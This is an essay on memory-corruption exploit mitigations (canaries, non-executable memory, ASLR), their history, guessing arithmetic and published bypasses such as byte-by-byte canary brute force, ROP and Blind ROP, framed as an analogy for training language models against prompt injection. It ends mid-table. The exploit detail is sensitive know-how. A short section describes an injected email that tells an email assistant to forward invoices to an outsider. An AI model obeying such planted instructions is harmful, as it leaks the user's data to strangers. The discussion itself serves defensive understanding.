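# Exploit mitigations such as ASLR and stack canaries, and what they suggest about training models to resist prompt injection

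## Memory corruption, exploit mitigations and prompt injection

Exploit mitigations are defences that make a bug in a program harder to attack without fixing it. The best known are stack canaries, non-executable memory and address space layout randomisation (ASLR), and mainstream operating systems now ship with some version of all three. They deal with memory corruption, in which a program reads or writes memory that it should not, usually because of a mistake in code written in C or C++. In those languages, the programmer must check the length of every buffer (a stretch of memory set aside for data) and keep track of which memory is still in use. An attacker can sometimes use a mistake in this work to take control of the machine, and the input or program that does so is called an exploit.

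More recently, security researchers have compared these defences with the training that teaches language models to ignore malicious instructions hidden in emails and web pages. Judging that comparison requires knowing what the older defences do to an actual attack, which a very small program can show.

### A stack overflow, step by step

The program comes from *Memory Corruption and Exploit Mitigations*, a page of course notes from Portland State University. Its one flawed function reserves a 64-byte buffer called `buf` and then calls `gets(buf)`. The library routine `gets` copies a line of input into the buffer, but it doesn't receive the buffer's length, so it copies until the line ends. The 2011 C standard removed `gets` because it was so dangerous.

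The damage depends on what lies next to the buffer. Each time a program calls a function, it sets up a stack frame, which holds the function's local variables, a saved base pointer (bookkeeping for the calling function) and the return address, the place in the code where execution resumes once the function has finished. In simplified form:

```
low addresses
    buf (64 bytes)         gets() starts writing here
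    saved base pointer
    return address         the processor jumps here at the end
high addresses
```

The stack grows towards low addresses, but a copy fills a buffer from low to high, so input that is too long overwrites the saved base pointer and then the return address. The processor keeps no record of which bytes came from the program and which came from outside it. When the function ends, the processor jumps to whatever address is now in the return address slot.

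The attacker first has to measure the distance from the start of the buffer to the saved return address. Students at Portland State do this by feeding the program 200 characters arranged so that each run of four occurs only once. The program crashes while trying to jump to an address that spells "laaa", and the position of those four characters in the pattern shows that the distance is 76 bytes. The buffer takes up 64 of them, the saved base pointer four, and other space in the frame the rest. The attacker can then send 76 bytes of filler followed by a four-byte address, and the processor will jump to that address. In the exercise, the target is `win`, a function that prints a message but that the program never calls.

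*StackGuard* (Cowan, Pu et al., 1998) describes the classic attack, in which the input contains machine code, typically a few instructions that start a command shell. The input also overwrites the return address so that it points to this code in the buffer. If the program runs as root, the Unix administrator account, the attacker gets a shell with full control of the system. If the program takes its input from a network, the attacker can do this remotely.

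The attacker does not need to know the exact addresses. They can write the new address several times over the region where the return address probably lies, and put a long run of do-nothing instructions before the code so that a jump to any point in the run leads to it. Published guides had made such attacks fairly easy by the late 1990s. Cowan and colleagues wrote that hundreds of exploits had been reported and that new instances were "not intellectually interesting", though still critical to security in practice.

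### Three defences on the same program

A stack canary is a secret value that compiler-generated code places between the local variables and the return address. An overflow of this kind writes to memory in order, so it cannot reach the return address without overwriting the canary. Just before the function returns, added instructions check the value and stop the program if it has changed. When the attack in the Portland State example is run against this defense, the program terminates with the error message "stack smashing detected".

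`gets` still copies without limit, though, so the attacker can still overwrite whatever lies between the buffer and the canary. Cowan announced StackGuard, the first canary system, on the security mailing list Bugtraq on 18 December 1997. Tim Newsham (1997) replied there the next day that it protected only the return address and left many programs open to overflows of other local variables and of global data, and Cowan (1997) agreed within hours.

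The StackGuard tests support Newsham's point. Cowan and colleagues ran a working exploit against each of eight programs with known holes, then recompiled the programs with canaries and repeated the attacks. Every exploit produced a shell before the change, and none did after it. But the exploits for two of the programs, SuperProbe and Perl, did not overwrite a return address. One overwrote a function pointer (a stored address of code to call later) and the other overwrote global data. The canaries had stopped them by accident, by shifting other things in memory, and adjusted versions of both attacks produced a root shell. The sample was small, as Cowan and colleagues admitted, because exploit code and old source code were hard to get. The two adjusted attacks are probably the more useful result, because running old exploits against a new defence shows very little about how well it would stop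 attackers who know about it.

With non-executable memory, the operating system marks each block of memory as writable or executable, never both, and the processor enforces the marking. In the example program, the attacker's machine code still arrives in the buffer, and the overwritten return address still points to it. The processor jumps to the buffer but can't run the code there, so the program crashes.

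This does not stop the version of the attack that jumps to `win`, because `win` is the program's own code and the processor is allowed to run it. Real attackers do the same with more useful targets, such as the library function that starts a shell. This technique is called code reuse. Cowan and colleagues pointed out in 1998 that an attacker "may not even need to inject attack code at all" if a suitable fragment existed in the program.

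To reuse code, however, the attacker has to know where it is. Under ASLR, the operating system loads the stack, the heap (memory that a program requests as it runs) and the libraries at random addresses that change each time the program starts. An address that pointed to a library function in one run probably points to nothing useful in the next, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program. But `win` belongs to the main program, which loads at a fixed address unless the developer compiled it as a "position-independent executable", so the students' attack still works under ASLR without that option. If the developer did use it, the attacker has to guess the address or learn it. Learning an address can be easy because ASLR moves a library as one block, so a single leaked address reveals the position of everything else in that library. A bug or side channel that reveals such a secret is called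 an information leak.

Anyone who looks at these defences one at a time can dismiss each of them, and people did. The developers of PaX, the Linux hardening project that introduced ASLR, answered them in a design document of 2003. Protection against injected code looks pointless if the attacker can reuse existing code, and protection against reuse looks pointless if the attacker can inject new code, but a system with both closes each way round the other. The PaX developers were also frank about what remained. With non-executable memory and full ASLR switched on, they counted the following attacks as still possible:

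- With complete reliability, attacks that feed false data to the program's own code, running in its normal order, and need no addresses to do it. An overflow that flips the variable recording whether a user is an administrator would be one.
- With complete reliability, code reuse by an attacker who can read the addresses through an information leak.
- With a small probability, code reuse by an attacker who has to guess.

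### Removing bugs and raising the cost of using them

The program still contains its call to `gets`. A programmer can fix that bug by changing one line to call a routine that accepts the buffer's length and stops there. Removing the whole class of bugs requires something that rules out the mistake everywhere, as memory-safe languages such as Rust and Java do for ordinary code. Mitigations aim to make the remaining bugs harder to exploit. The PaX developers wrote at the top of their design document that their goal was to contain the techniques that exploit bugs, and that they had no interest in finding and fixing the bugs themselves.

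The difference shows up clearly in the model of an attack that Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, in *SoK*, drew up in 2013. For an attack like the one above it has six steps:

1. A pointer (a variable that holds an address) goes outside the memory it belongs to, or outlives it.
2. The program uses that pointer to read or write.
3. The write changes a code address, such as a return address.
4. The new value has to be the correct address of the code that the attacker wants to run.
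5. The program loads the changed address and jumps.
6. The attacker's chosen code runs.

Memory safety acts at steps 1 and 2, and an attacker stopped there has no working bug to exploit. ASLR acts at step 4, a canary check comes just before step 5, and non-executable memory stops injected code at step 6. An attacker stopped by one of these later defences still has a working bug and can look for another way to exploit it, by reusing existing code or changing only data.

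Removing memory-corruption bugs altogether is much better than mitigating them, but developers still used mitigations, mostly because there was so much existing code. Szekeres and colleagues called rewriting everything in safe languages unrealistic, given the billions of existing lines of C and C++ and the low-level control that operating systems need. Adding checks to existing C was also possible in the 1990s. Cowan and colleagues discussed a compiler patch by Richard Jones and Paul Kelly that checked the bounds of every array. They judged it strictly more secure than their own canary tool but noted that it slowed programs substantially. Canaries slowed programs less. They added 6% to the processor time of a large program (the compiler itself), while a small indexing tool took between 42% and 80% longer.

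In his Bugtraq reply, Cowan accepted that code without overflows was "a preferable solution", but he thought it was a long way off because reports of new overflows were not slowing down. The StackGuard paper also argued that canaries make fixes less urgent. A canary turns a takeover of the machine into a crash, so the developer still has to fix the bug but can wait until the next release.

Exploits take expertise and time to write, among other things, and the defences affect these requirements unevenly. The history of mitigations on isopenbsdsecu.re, a site about the security of the operating system OpenBSD, includes this description of an early measure that shifted the stack by a random amount: it "doesn't really give any real security, but it raises the bar for script-kiddies", meaning people who run attacks that others wrote. Most exploits of 1998 relied on one fixed layout of the stack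 frame, so Cowan and colleagues reckoned that any change to the layout would have stopped most of them until attackers took the time to write less brittle ones.

A defence may also force the attacker to find extra bugs. To write the correct canary back into place, an attacker first needs a way to read it, and Cowan noted that StackGuard gave each function its own canary, so a leak in one function did not help in attacking another. Failed attempts also risk detection. The PaX developers expected guessing to make attacks "noisy", since nearly every wrong guess crashes the target and an administrator can watch for crashes. Cowan listed the alarm among StackGuard's main benefits, because the owner learns from an attempted attack that the program has a hole and can then have it fixed.

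An attacker needs expertise and working hours only once, to develop the exploit, and can then give it to anybody. Whoever uses it still faces failed guesses and the risk of discovery with each new target.

### From the Anderson report to default settings

*Memory Errors*, by van der Veen, dutt-Sharma and colleagues, traces the first public discussion of memory corruption to a 1972 study by a US Air Force computer security panel, usually called the Anderson report. It described an operating system that moved data between a user's memory and its own without properly checking the addresses, so a user could overwrite part of the system, plant code there and take control of the machine. The panel considered patching known faults one by one futile for the level of security the Air Force wanted.

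Little changed until the evening of 2 November 1988, when a self-spreading program got loose on the internet. Spafford (1988), in *The Internet Worm Program*, took it apart within weeks. The Morris worm, as people came to call it after its author, reached thousands of machines. One of its ways in was `fingerd`, a service that told remote users who was logged in, and the flaw was the one in the Portland State exercise. `fingerd` read its input with `gets` into a buffer on the stack, 512 bytes long according to UC Davis' *Vulnerability Description*. (The worm also used a debugging option in the mail program `sendmail`, and it guessed passwords.)

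The response in 1988 was to remove bugs. Programmers at Berkeley searched their system's network servers for calls to `gets`, found them in only two servers, and published a repaired `fingerd`. Spafford wanted to go further and replace the whole family of unchecked routines. He complained that experienced C programmers knew about the danger and still used them.

The first mitigations came nine years later. In 1997 Alexander Peslyak, who writes as Solar Designer, released a patch that made the stack non-executable on Linux, and a few months later he published a way around it. StackGuard followed at the turn of the year. In 2000 PaX extended non-executable memory from the stack to all of a program's data, and van der Veen and colleagues date its introduction of ASLR to July 2001.

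Operating systems adopted these mitigations at very different speeds. OpenBSD was early, with a non-executable stack and heap on several kinds of processor by November 2002. In January 2003 its founder announced further changes in *recent security changes in openbsd* (de Raadt, 2003). These included a rule that memory is never both writable and executable, and a canary system called ProPolice, which also rearranges local variables so that an overflowing buffer cannot reach the pointers among them. OpenBSD began placing libraries at random addresses in November 2003. Microsoft added non-executable memory to Windows XP in a service pack in August 2004, the Linux kernel enabled a weak form of ASLR in 2005, and Windows Vista offered ASLR in January 2007 to programs whose developers had opted in. Apple added ASLR to its phones in 2011. Most modern Linux distributions enable it by default, according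 to Ubuntu's *Address Space Layout Randomization (ASLR)*.

By 2013, the three defences were standard. Szekeres and colleagues reported that these defences made exploitation "much harder", but that real attacks could still defeat every protection then in use. Systems have since added further layers, including control-flow integrity, which checks that a program's jumps go only to targets its design allows, and hardware that keeps a protected second copy of each return address.

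### Prompt injection

Suppose someone asks an assistant built on a language model to summarise the morning's email, and a stranger's message tells the assistant to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. If the assistant forwards them, the stranger has carried out a prompt injection, in which text from an untrusted source makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. Developers can train against this by showing the model many such messages and rewarding it for getting on with the summary. The learned tendency to ignore such instructions is trained resistance. Security researchers see a resemblance to `gets`, the C function that copies input into memory without checking its length. Portland State's notes trace memory corruption partly to a decision to keep code and data in the same memory, with no hardware tag to distinguish instructions from user input. A language model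 likewise takes in the user's request and the stranger's email as one run of text, and nothing in that text reliably separates instructions to follow from content to read. Training doesn't change this, much as a canary doesn't remove the unchecked copy, so if the comparison holds, trained resistance makes attacks harder but leaves the underlying weakness in place.

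## The arithmetic of guessing and leaking secrets

Canaries and ASLR both rely on a number the attacker does not know, so we can calculate how many guesses an attacker needs to get past them. A number that can take 2^n equally likely values has n bits of entropy, and each extra bit doubles the number of values. If some values come up more often than others, the attacker tries those first and needs fewer guesses than the formulas below give.

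### Fixed and redrawn secrets

A wrong guess usually crashes the process that receives it. The attacker's odds then depend on whether the next process has the same secret. Many web servers, including Apache, have a parent process that copies itself to handle incoming connections. Each copy, or child process, inherits the parent's canary and memory layout. When a child crashes, the parent makes another with the same secrets, so the attacker can rule out the wrong value and keep guessing. Other servers, such as the remote-login service SSH, reload the program for every connection, which creates new secrets each time.

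Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, worked out the average number of guesses for both cases. Write N for 2^n. If the secret stays fixed, the chance that the attacker succeeds at exactly the t-th guess is the chance of missing t − 1 times and then hitting, and almost everything in the product cancels:

```
(N-1)/N × (N-2)/(N-1) × ... × (N-t+1)/(N-t+2) × 1/(N-t+1) = 1/N
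```

The right value is therefore equally likely to be anywhere on the list, so finding it takes an average of (N + 1)/2 guesses, or about 2^(n−1).

If the secret changes after every failure, crossing values off is useless, and each guess has a chance of 1/N whatever came before. Let E be the average number of guesses. The attacker makes one guess and, with probability 1 − 1/N, is back at the start:

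```
E = 1 + (1 - 1/N) × E,   so   E = N = 2^n
```

Redrawing the secret after each guess doubles the attacker's work, as one extra bit of entropy would. Redrawing it more often doesn't help, because changing the secret twice between guesses has the same effect as changing it once.

The difference between fixed and redrawn secrets matters more to an attacker with a deadline than the averages suggest. An attacker is certain to find a fixed secret within N guesses, but if the secret is redrawn after each guess, the chance of at least one success in k guesses is 1 − (1 − 1/N)^k. The same formula fits repeated independent attempts on a language model. In *On the effectiveness of NX, SSP, RenewSSP and ASLR against stack buffer overflows*, Marco-Gisbert and Ripoll (2014) reported that this chance reaches 50% after 0.69N guesses and 95% only after about 3N.

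PaX, the early Linux version of ASLR, randomised 16 of the 32 bits in a library's address on 32-bit Intel processors. It could not randomise the lowest 12 bits because they give the position within a page, the 4,096-byte unit in which the system manages memory. It also left the top four bits alone so that large blocks of memory would still fit. The libraries could therefore be in any of 65,536 positions. An attacker needs 32,768 guesses on average if the layout stays fixed and 65,536 if it changes after each crash. At 1,000 guesses a second, the rate that Marco-Gisbert and Ripoll assumed, that takes 33 seconds or 66 seconds respectively. Randomising the top four bits as well would have increased the 33 seconds to about nine minutes.

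The n in these formulas is the number of bits the attacker must guess, which may be fewer than the system randomises. PaX also shifted the stack by 24 random bits, so an attacker who needed both a stack address and a library address at once would have to guess 40 bits. Shacham and colleagues reduced this to 16 by using a pointer the program had already left on the stack, and their attack on a real server took minutes.

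They thought moving to 64-bit machines was the most promising remedy, because at least 40 bits would be available for randomisation. At 1,000 guesses a second, guessing 40 bits takes about 17 years on average, and somebody would surely notice an attack that long. But a system may not use all the available bits. Ten years later, Marco-Gisbert and Ripoll put the entropy of library addresses on 64-bit systems at 28 bits, which an attacker could guess in 134 million tries on average, or 37 hours at the same rate.

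### One guess at each of a million machines

An attacker who doesn't care which machine they break into can spread their guesses across many machines. Suppose they send one guess to each of a million machines, all with the same bug and 16 bits of randomisation. They can expect about 15 successes (1,000,000 / 65,536) and nearly a million crashes. The chance that every guess fails is about one in four million. Redrawing the secrets makes no difference, because no machine receives a second guess.

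Capturing 15 machines out of a million might suit someone spreading a worm, since each captured machine can attack others. It's nearly worthless to a spy who wants one particular machine and has a 1 in 65,536 chance of getting it. More entropy makes both attacks harder. With 28 bits, an attacker would have to run about 270 campaigns of this size to expect a single success.

The defence also relies on the crashes, which the PaX developers expected to reveal the attacker. But in the million-machine attack, each owner sees only one crash, which could have many other causes.

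Repeated crashes on one server are more conspicuous, but Shacham and colleagues doubted that automatic monitoring could do much about them. If the monitor acts only after ten crashes in a minute, an attacker can make nine guesses a minute and still expect to find a fixed 16-bit secret in two and a half days. If it shuts the server down, an attacker can take the service offline by causing crashes. Blocking the sender's address fails against an attacker who controls thousands of hijacked computers and uses each one once. Marco-Gisbert and Ripoll were more hopeful about systems that people watch, because a delay of a few hours may give those people enough time to respond. For a machine that nobody watches, they thought a defence should hold for years.

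### Guessing a canary one byte at a time

On 64-bit Linux, a canary is eight bytes long. One byte is always zero, because many C routines stop copying at a zero byte, and the other seven are random, which gives 56 random bits. If a server's child processes inherit the canary, an attacker who has to guess all seven bytes together needs about 2^55 attempts on average. That is 3.6 × 10^16 attempts, which would take more than a million years at 1,000 a second.

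The attacker may not have to guess all of the canary's random bytes at once. If the bug lets them choose exactly where the overflow stops, they can overwrite only the first random byte and leave the rest as it was. A wrong guess fails the check and crashes the child process, while a right guess leaves the canary unchanged and the server answers normally. The attacker tries up to 256 values, keeps the one that works, and extends the overflow by one byte to test the next.

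Each byte takes 128.5 guesses on average, so seven bytes take about 900, and never more than 1,792. At 1,000 guesses a second, the attack that should have lasted a million years takes about one second. (Petsios (2015), in *DynaGuard*, gives 2,048 attempts as the average for a canary with eight random bytes. That is the maximum, and the average is about half of it.)

The secret has as much entropy as before, but the attacker can now check each byte separately, so the possibilities for each byte add instead of multiplying, giving 7 × 256 instead of 256^7. The attack works only if the child processes inherit the canary, the attacker can tell a crash from a normal response, and the overflow writes nothing beyond the chosen byte. Most overflows from C's string routines fail the last condition because those routines add a zero byte at the end. Marco-Gisbert and Ripoll considered suitable bugs uncommon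 but very dangerous where they exist.

Redrawing helps far more here. If every child process received its own canary, as Marco-Gisbert and Ripoll had proposed under the name RenewSSP, a byte guessed correctly for one child would not help against the next. The attacker would have to guess all seven bytes at once, which would take 2^56 attempts instead of 900, a gain of about 46 bits. The finding that redrawing adds at most one bit holds only if the attacker learns nothing from a wrong guess except that the whole guess was wrong.

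### Combining secrets

Real programs use canaries and ASLR together, so an attacker who overwrites a return address needs both secrets. If both must be right in the same attempt, the possibilities multiply. A 56-bit canary and a 28-bit address together have 84 unknown bits, which would take hundreds of trillions of years to guess.

An attacker can work in two stages against a server whose child processes inherit its secrets. The first stage guesses the canary, using an overflow that stops there and so tests nothing else. Once the attacker knows the canary, they write it back correctly in every later attempt and guess addresses. The total number of guesses is then the sum of the guesses for each stage. The table gives the average number of guesses for each case.

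| What the attacker guesses | Children inherit the secrets | New secrets for every attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Canary, all at once | 2^55 | 2^56 |
| Canary, byte by byte | about 900 | does not work |
| Library address | 2^27 | 2^28 |
| Canary all at once, and address | 2^55 + 2^27 | 2^84 |
| Canary byte by byte, and address | about 900 + 2^27 | does not work |

When the work of defeating two defences adds, the harder one accounts for nearly all of the total. In the fourth row, ASLR adds less than a millionth to the work of finding the canary. In the fifth, the canary adds almost nothing to the 37 hours the attacker needs to find the address. SSH has the same two defences as both rows, but there the work multiplies, because SSH reloads the program for each connection.

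### What a leak does to the numbers

All of these figures assume that the attacker has to guess. Strackx, Younan and colleagues (2009), in *Breaking the memory secrecy assumption*, pointed out that canaries and ASLR both depend on attackers being unable to read the program's memory. An attacker who can read part of the secret has to guess only the remaining bits, and one who can read all of it needs a single attempt instead of an average of 2^(n−1), however large n is.

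ASLR shifts a whole library by a single random amount, so an attacker who learns the address of one function in it can calculate the address of any other. Suppose a bug reveals that a library function is at address `0x7f3a1c2605a0`. In the attacker's own copy of the library, that function is `0x605a0` bytes from the start. Subtracting this offset from the leaked address gives the library's starting address, `0x7f3a1c200000`, and adding another function's offset to that gives the other function's address.

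Two secrets multiply the number of guesses an attacker needs only if a single leak cannot reveal both. In the simplest 64-bit stack frame, the canary, the saved base pointer and the return address sit next to each other and take up eight bytes each. A bug that lets the attacker read 24 bytes past the end of the buffer reveals the canary, an address on the stack and an address in the program's code. If that code address belongs to the library the attacker wants to use, one read replaces guessing the 84 bits from the previous example. If no single bug could have reached both secrets, the attacker would have needed a second leak or would have had to guess the remaining secret.

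Leaks limit what extra entropy can achieve. Suppose one exploitable bug in a hundred also lets the attacker read the secret. Averaged across all those bugs, the attacker's chance of succeeding at the first attempt is about one in a hundred, whether the secret has 28 bits or 56, because the extra bits help only with the 99 bugs that don't reveal it.

Leaks may also be easier to get than the example suggests, because the bug that corrupts memory can often supply the leak too. Szekeres and colleagues described a common method in browsers, in which the attacker uses the bug to overwrite the stored length of a text string. A script on the attacker's web page then reads far past the string's real end, does the subtraction, and builds the exploit on the victim's machine.

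Shacham and colleagues noted that frequently re-randomizing addresses limits the damage from a leak, since a leaked layout soon goes out of date. This helps if the attacker has to come back later, but not if the script reads the address and uses it within the same run of the program.

### Attacks as paths

Guessing formulas describe one obstacle. To find out whether the attacker has to face that obstacle at all, researchers have drawn maps of whole attacks. The six steps that Szekeres and colleagues set out in 2013, from an invalid pointer to the running of the attacker's code, are one route on such a map. After step 2, when the program reads or writes through the invalid pointer, the routes divide:

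- The attacker overwrites the program's instructions. Making code read-only stops this, except where a browser generates code as it runs and has to leave it writable for a moment.
- The attacker overwrites a code address and takes over the program's flow, which is the route with all six steps.
- The attacker changes only ordinary data. No code address changes, so non-executable memory and checks on return addresses have nothing to catch.
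- The attacker makes the program output something secret. Apart from memory safety, Szekeres and colleagues thought that only randomising the stored form of all data might stop this.

The map also has a loop, because a corrupted pointer can serve as the invalid pointer in step 1 of another round. An attacker can therefore use the bug once to leak an address and again to take control. The map also shows why a defence on one route may do nothing about another.

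Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert (2026), in *On the Fragility of Memory Error Exploit Mitigations*, considered this map too coarse. The map puts each defence in one category, although many fit several, and treats an attack as a mostly linear sequence of steps, when real attackers repeat steps and learn something each time. They replaced it with a graph that a computer can search.

Each node in the graph is something the attacker has or can do, such as "can read memory" or "has corrupted a function pointer". Each edge is an action that leads from one node to another. Four special nodes represent knowledge: where the code is, what the code contains, where the data is and what the data means. Some actions need several things at once. For example, to make use of overwriting a function pointer, an attacker may need write access, the pointer's location and the address of some code worth running. In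 other cases, any one of several routes is enough. A defence removes edges or withholds knowledge, and its entry lists the other defences its designers assumed were in place.

The search starts with what every attacker has, which is the memory that the program allocates and the ability to send the program data. It adds every node whose requirements are already met, and repeats until there is nothing left to add. The three goals are to disclose information, break access rules and make the program carry out arbitrary computations. If the search reaches any of them under the designers' own assumptions, the defence counts as fragile in its design. Jacobs and colleagues define fragility more broadly, as a defence's tendency to fail when assumptions about its setting, the attacker or other defences turn out to be wrong or only partly true. To study that, they change the assumptions and run the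 search again.

Their analysis of code randomisation shows how this works. Researchers tried to improve on ordinary ASLR by scattering the code much more finely.

1. Instruction location randomisation (ILR) shuffles the code within the program, so that one leaked address no longer reveals the rest. But an attacker who can read memory can read the code itself, find usable fragments and chain them together. The search reaches arbitrary code execution.
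2. Execute-only memory lets the processor run code that the program cannot read, which deletes the edge from "can read memory" to "knows what the code contains". The program's data still holds function pointers and return addresses, however. An attacker who leaks these can reuse whole functions, which is clumsier than chaining fragments but often sufficient.
3. Readactor++, a later defence, replaces those pointers with opaque identifiers. The attacker can no longer learn where a function is, but they can copy one identifier over another, and the program will call the wrong function for them. The search still reaches a goal.
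4. Jacobs and colleagues then added a hypothetical fourth layer that randomises where data lies, so the attacker cannot find the identifiers to copy. The search got round it through leaked data addresses. Only after they blocked those leaks too did the paths for code reuse and data-only attacks disappear.

Every layer in this sequence worked as designed, but after each of the first three the attacker had another way through. Jacobs and colleagues write that researchers took more than a decade to show that randomising code alone could not stop code reuse.

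The same method can test combinations that people are unlikely to check by hand. In a program written partly in C and partly in Rust, control-flow integrity checks the jumps in the C part, while the Rust part relies on its pointers being valid and has no such checks. Each part is safe from hijacking on its own. But a bug in the C part can overwrite a pointer that the Rust part later calls, and the search finds this path when it pools what the attacker can do in both parts. Jacobs and colleagues listed 55 minimal sets of defences that closed every path in C code, but only four still did so when the C code was combined with Rust. Those four prevent invalid pointers from arising, whereas many of the others act only when the program uses one.

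They also reran the search without non-executable memory or read-only code, which current graphics processors lack. Every defence against control-flow hijacking became fragile, because the attacker could overwrite the code.

### Paths that are missing from the model

Finding a path in the graph is good evidence against a defence, but finding none is weaker evidence in its favour, because the graph contains only the actions that somebody thought to include. Jacobs and colleagues built their graph from published attacks and concede that "absolute completeness is unattainable".

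One of their checks has a similar limitation. The search found all four known ways around a defence that checks writes to memory but not reads. Two of the graph's three designers, Jacobs and Volckaert, had published a study of that defence, *Not Quite Write* (2024), two years earlier, so they already knew what the search ought to find. The result shows that the designers encoded the attacks correctly, but it can't show that the graph would have predicted them.

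An edge that a designer has marked as closed may also be open in practice. For instance, a check on a whole array might miss an overflow from one field to the next inside it. Jacobs and colleagues leave these cases out because they depend on implementation details and need experiments. The graph also contains no quantities, so it can show that an attacker who learns a secret will get through, but not whether learning it takes 900 guesses or 2^55.

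The guessing formulas do supply that number, but only for the guessing method somebody had in mind. The figure for guessing a whole canary was correct from the beginning, but it doesn't account for an attacker who stops the overflow after one byte. Petsios credits Ben Hawkes with introducing that technique at a conference in 2006, eight years after the StackGuard paper.

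## Laboratory attacks on canaries, address randomisation and their successors

People found most of the missing paths by building and running attacks. After 1997, researchers built a working attack against nearly every new mitigation, and defenders often designed the next mitigation to counter that attack. Each attack required certain conditions, which usually matter more than its speed.

### Reusing the program's own code

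Solar Designer (1997) wrote the first non-executable stack for Linux and also described how to get around it. In June 1997, he told other kernel developers in *Non-executable stack patch* that an attacker could point the return address at a function in libc, the standard C library that practically every Unix program loads. He thought this method, known as return-to-libc, was probably the best way past his patch, but the attacker had to know exactly which version of the library the target used. Someone with an account on the machine could look that up, while a remote attacker would have a harder time.

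Two months later he posted working attacks to Bugtraq in *Getting around non-executable stack (and fix)*. The targets were a printing command and a terminal program, and both attacks required an account on the machine. The input held the address of a library function that runs shell commands and the address of the shell's name, which was also in the library. It contained no machine code, whereas the patch was designed for attacks that supply their own.

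The same message included a repaired version of the patch, which loaded libraries at addresses containing a zero byte. C string routines, the source of most overflows, stop at such a byte, so an attacker could no longer write a library address followed by the function's arguments. Solar Designer admitted that calling a harmful function without arguments might still work. Less than six months later, Rafal Wojtczuk's *Defeating Solar Designer's Non-executable Stack Patch* (1998) described two general ways around the repaired version. Each program reaches library functions through its own table, which the repair had not moved, and Wojtczuk used this table to call the string-copying function. The patch also covered only the stack, so code in other data areas could still run.

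Solar Designer (1998) ended his reply by saying that attackers could bypass the patch, that there was still a reason to use it, and that people should still fix known overflows. He argued that attacks that bypassed it took longer to adapt to a particular system, so more administrators would notice them in time. Some targets also gave the attacker only one try, because a person whose network program crashes won't keep restarting it. Wojtczuk agreed that the patch stopped people who relied on ready-made scripts.

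PaX later made the other data areas non-executable, which left attackers with only the code already in the program. Defenders had some reason to think this was a serious restriction, because a return-to-libc attacker seemed limited to calling whole functions one after another, and a defender could remove the most dangerous functions from the library.

*The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone* (Shacham, 2007) introduced return-oriented programming (ROP), which lets an attacker work without calling any functions by chaining together fragments of a few instructions that each end in a return instruction. A return takes the next address from the stack and jumps to it, so an attacker who fills the stack with the addresses of fragments can run them in sequence. One fragment might load a number from the stack, the next add it to another number, and a third store the result in memory.

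Shacham found his fragments by searching a library file, which *Return-oriented Programming* (2008), a set of conference slides, identifies as the libc of Fedora Core 4, a Linux distribution. The fragments were enough for memory access, arithmetic, branching and requests to the operating system, which together allow any computation. Many of the fragments were instructions that no programmer or compiler had put there. Intel instructions vary in length, so a processor that starts reading in the middle of one finds a different instruction. Removing dangerous functions therefore doesn't help, and Shacham's 2008 talk described the method as difficult to defeat by changing the compiler. The method doesn't depend on Intel's design either, since the later full paper, *Return-Oriented Programming*, also demonstrates it on SPARC, a very different processor.

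Shacham concluded that non-executable memory was "much less useful than previously thought". That seems right for skilled attackers, who lost very little capability. But the defence still stops injected code from running, and an attacker who reuses existing code must know what code the target contains and get past ASLR to find it.

### A timed attack on 32-bit ASLR

Three years before the ROP paper, Shacham and colleagues measured how long ASLR could keep a library's position secret. From a second computer on a fast local network, they attacked the Apache web server running on Linux with PaX's ASLR and non-executable memory switched on. The current version of Apache had no known overflow, so they added one modelled on a vulnerability in an Oracle module for Apache.

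Each guess sent Apache to a possible address for the library function that makes a program sleep. A wrong guess crashed the child process and closed the connection at once, while a right one made the connection hang for 16 seconds. The attackers could then work out where the rest of the library was, and used the same overflow again to get a shell.

Over ten trials, the attack took 216 seconds on average, ranging from 29 to 810. If the trials needed the expected average of 32,768 guesses, the attack made about 150 guesses a second. That is much slower than the 1,000 that Marco-Gisbert and Ripoll later assumed, but it was fast enough because there were only 16 bits to guess.

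Brad Spengler (2004), the developer of the Linux hardening project grsecurity, called the experiment a straw man. He pointed out that connections take about a hundred times longer to set up over the internet than on a local network. The attack also benefited from Apache's 150 simultaneous connections, which other services would not allow, and from a pointer on the stack that saved the attackers from guessing another 24 bits.

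These objections affect how long the attack takes more than they affect the conclusion. The 150 connections were Apache's default setting, and an attack a hundred times slower would still take only six hours on average. Spengler's point about crashes is stronger. PaX can save a copy of the program's memory when it detects an attempted attack, so an administrator can have it analysed, and then "the attacker's precious private bug will be killed". Grsecurity could also make a server wait 30 seconds after a crash before starting a new process, and at that rate 32,768 guesses would take eleven days.

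Shacham and colleagues doubted that administrators could respond so effectively. They argued that an average attack would be over before anyone had diagnosed the traffic, and that a server that shut itself down would be expensive, citing reports that Amazon lost about $180,000 for each hour offline. Spengler asked how that compared with 100,000 stolen credit card numbers. The two sides also disagreed about whether an administrator could distinguish a dangerous bug from one that only causes crashes. To show how hard this is, Shacham and colleagues noted that Apache's own developers believed for several days that a certain bug could only crash 32-bit Unix servers, until somebody released a working exploit. Spengler replied that PaX does not log every crash as an attack, so its logs help to separate the two.

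Shacham and colleagues concluded from the experiment that ASLR on 32-bit machines did little more than slow worms down slightly. That conclusion is too strong for programs that don't restart by themselves. If a document viewer crashes, the user may close it, and the attacker then has had only one guess, with a 1 in 65,536 chance of being right.

### Learning from crashes on 64-bit servers

*Hacking Blind* (Bittau, Belay and colleagues, 2014) showed that an attacker need not guess a whole 64-bit address at once if the server restarts after a crash. The attack also needed no copy of the target program. ROP attackers normally study their own copy to find useful fragments, so an owner who compiled the server privately, or never released it, might have expected some protection.

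Their attack, Blind ROP, requires an overflow on the stack that the attacker can control to the byte. The attacker mostly learns only whether each request crashed the server, and proceeds in three stages:

1. They guess the canary one byte at a time, then continue in the same way to the return address, which reveals where the program's code is. Some bytes of a 64-bit address are predictable, so an address takes about 640 requests.
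2. They point the return address at one place after another in the code. Most attempts crash the server, but some make it pause or carry on. Once they know one place that does this, they can put it after an unknown fragment to see whether that fragment ran and returned safely. Variations on this test reveal what the fragment does.
3. They combine enough fragments to make the server send them its own code over the network. After that, they can use ordinary ROP.

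Bittau and colleagues automated this in a tool called Braille, which got a shell on all three servers they tried it on. The servers ran 64-bit Linux with non-executable memory.

| Target | Requests | Time | Condition that helped the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| nginx web server with a bug from 2013 | 2,401 | 1 minute | Worker processes inherited their secrets |
| MySQL database with a flawed encryption library | 3,851 | 20 minutes | The overflow skipped the canary, and the main program had a fixed address |
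| Small private server written by a colleague | 1,950 | 5 minutes | Each connection got a copy of the same process |

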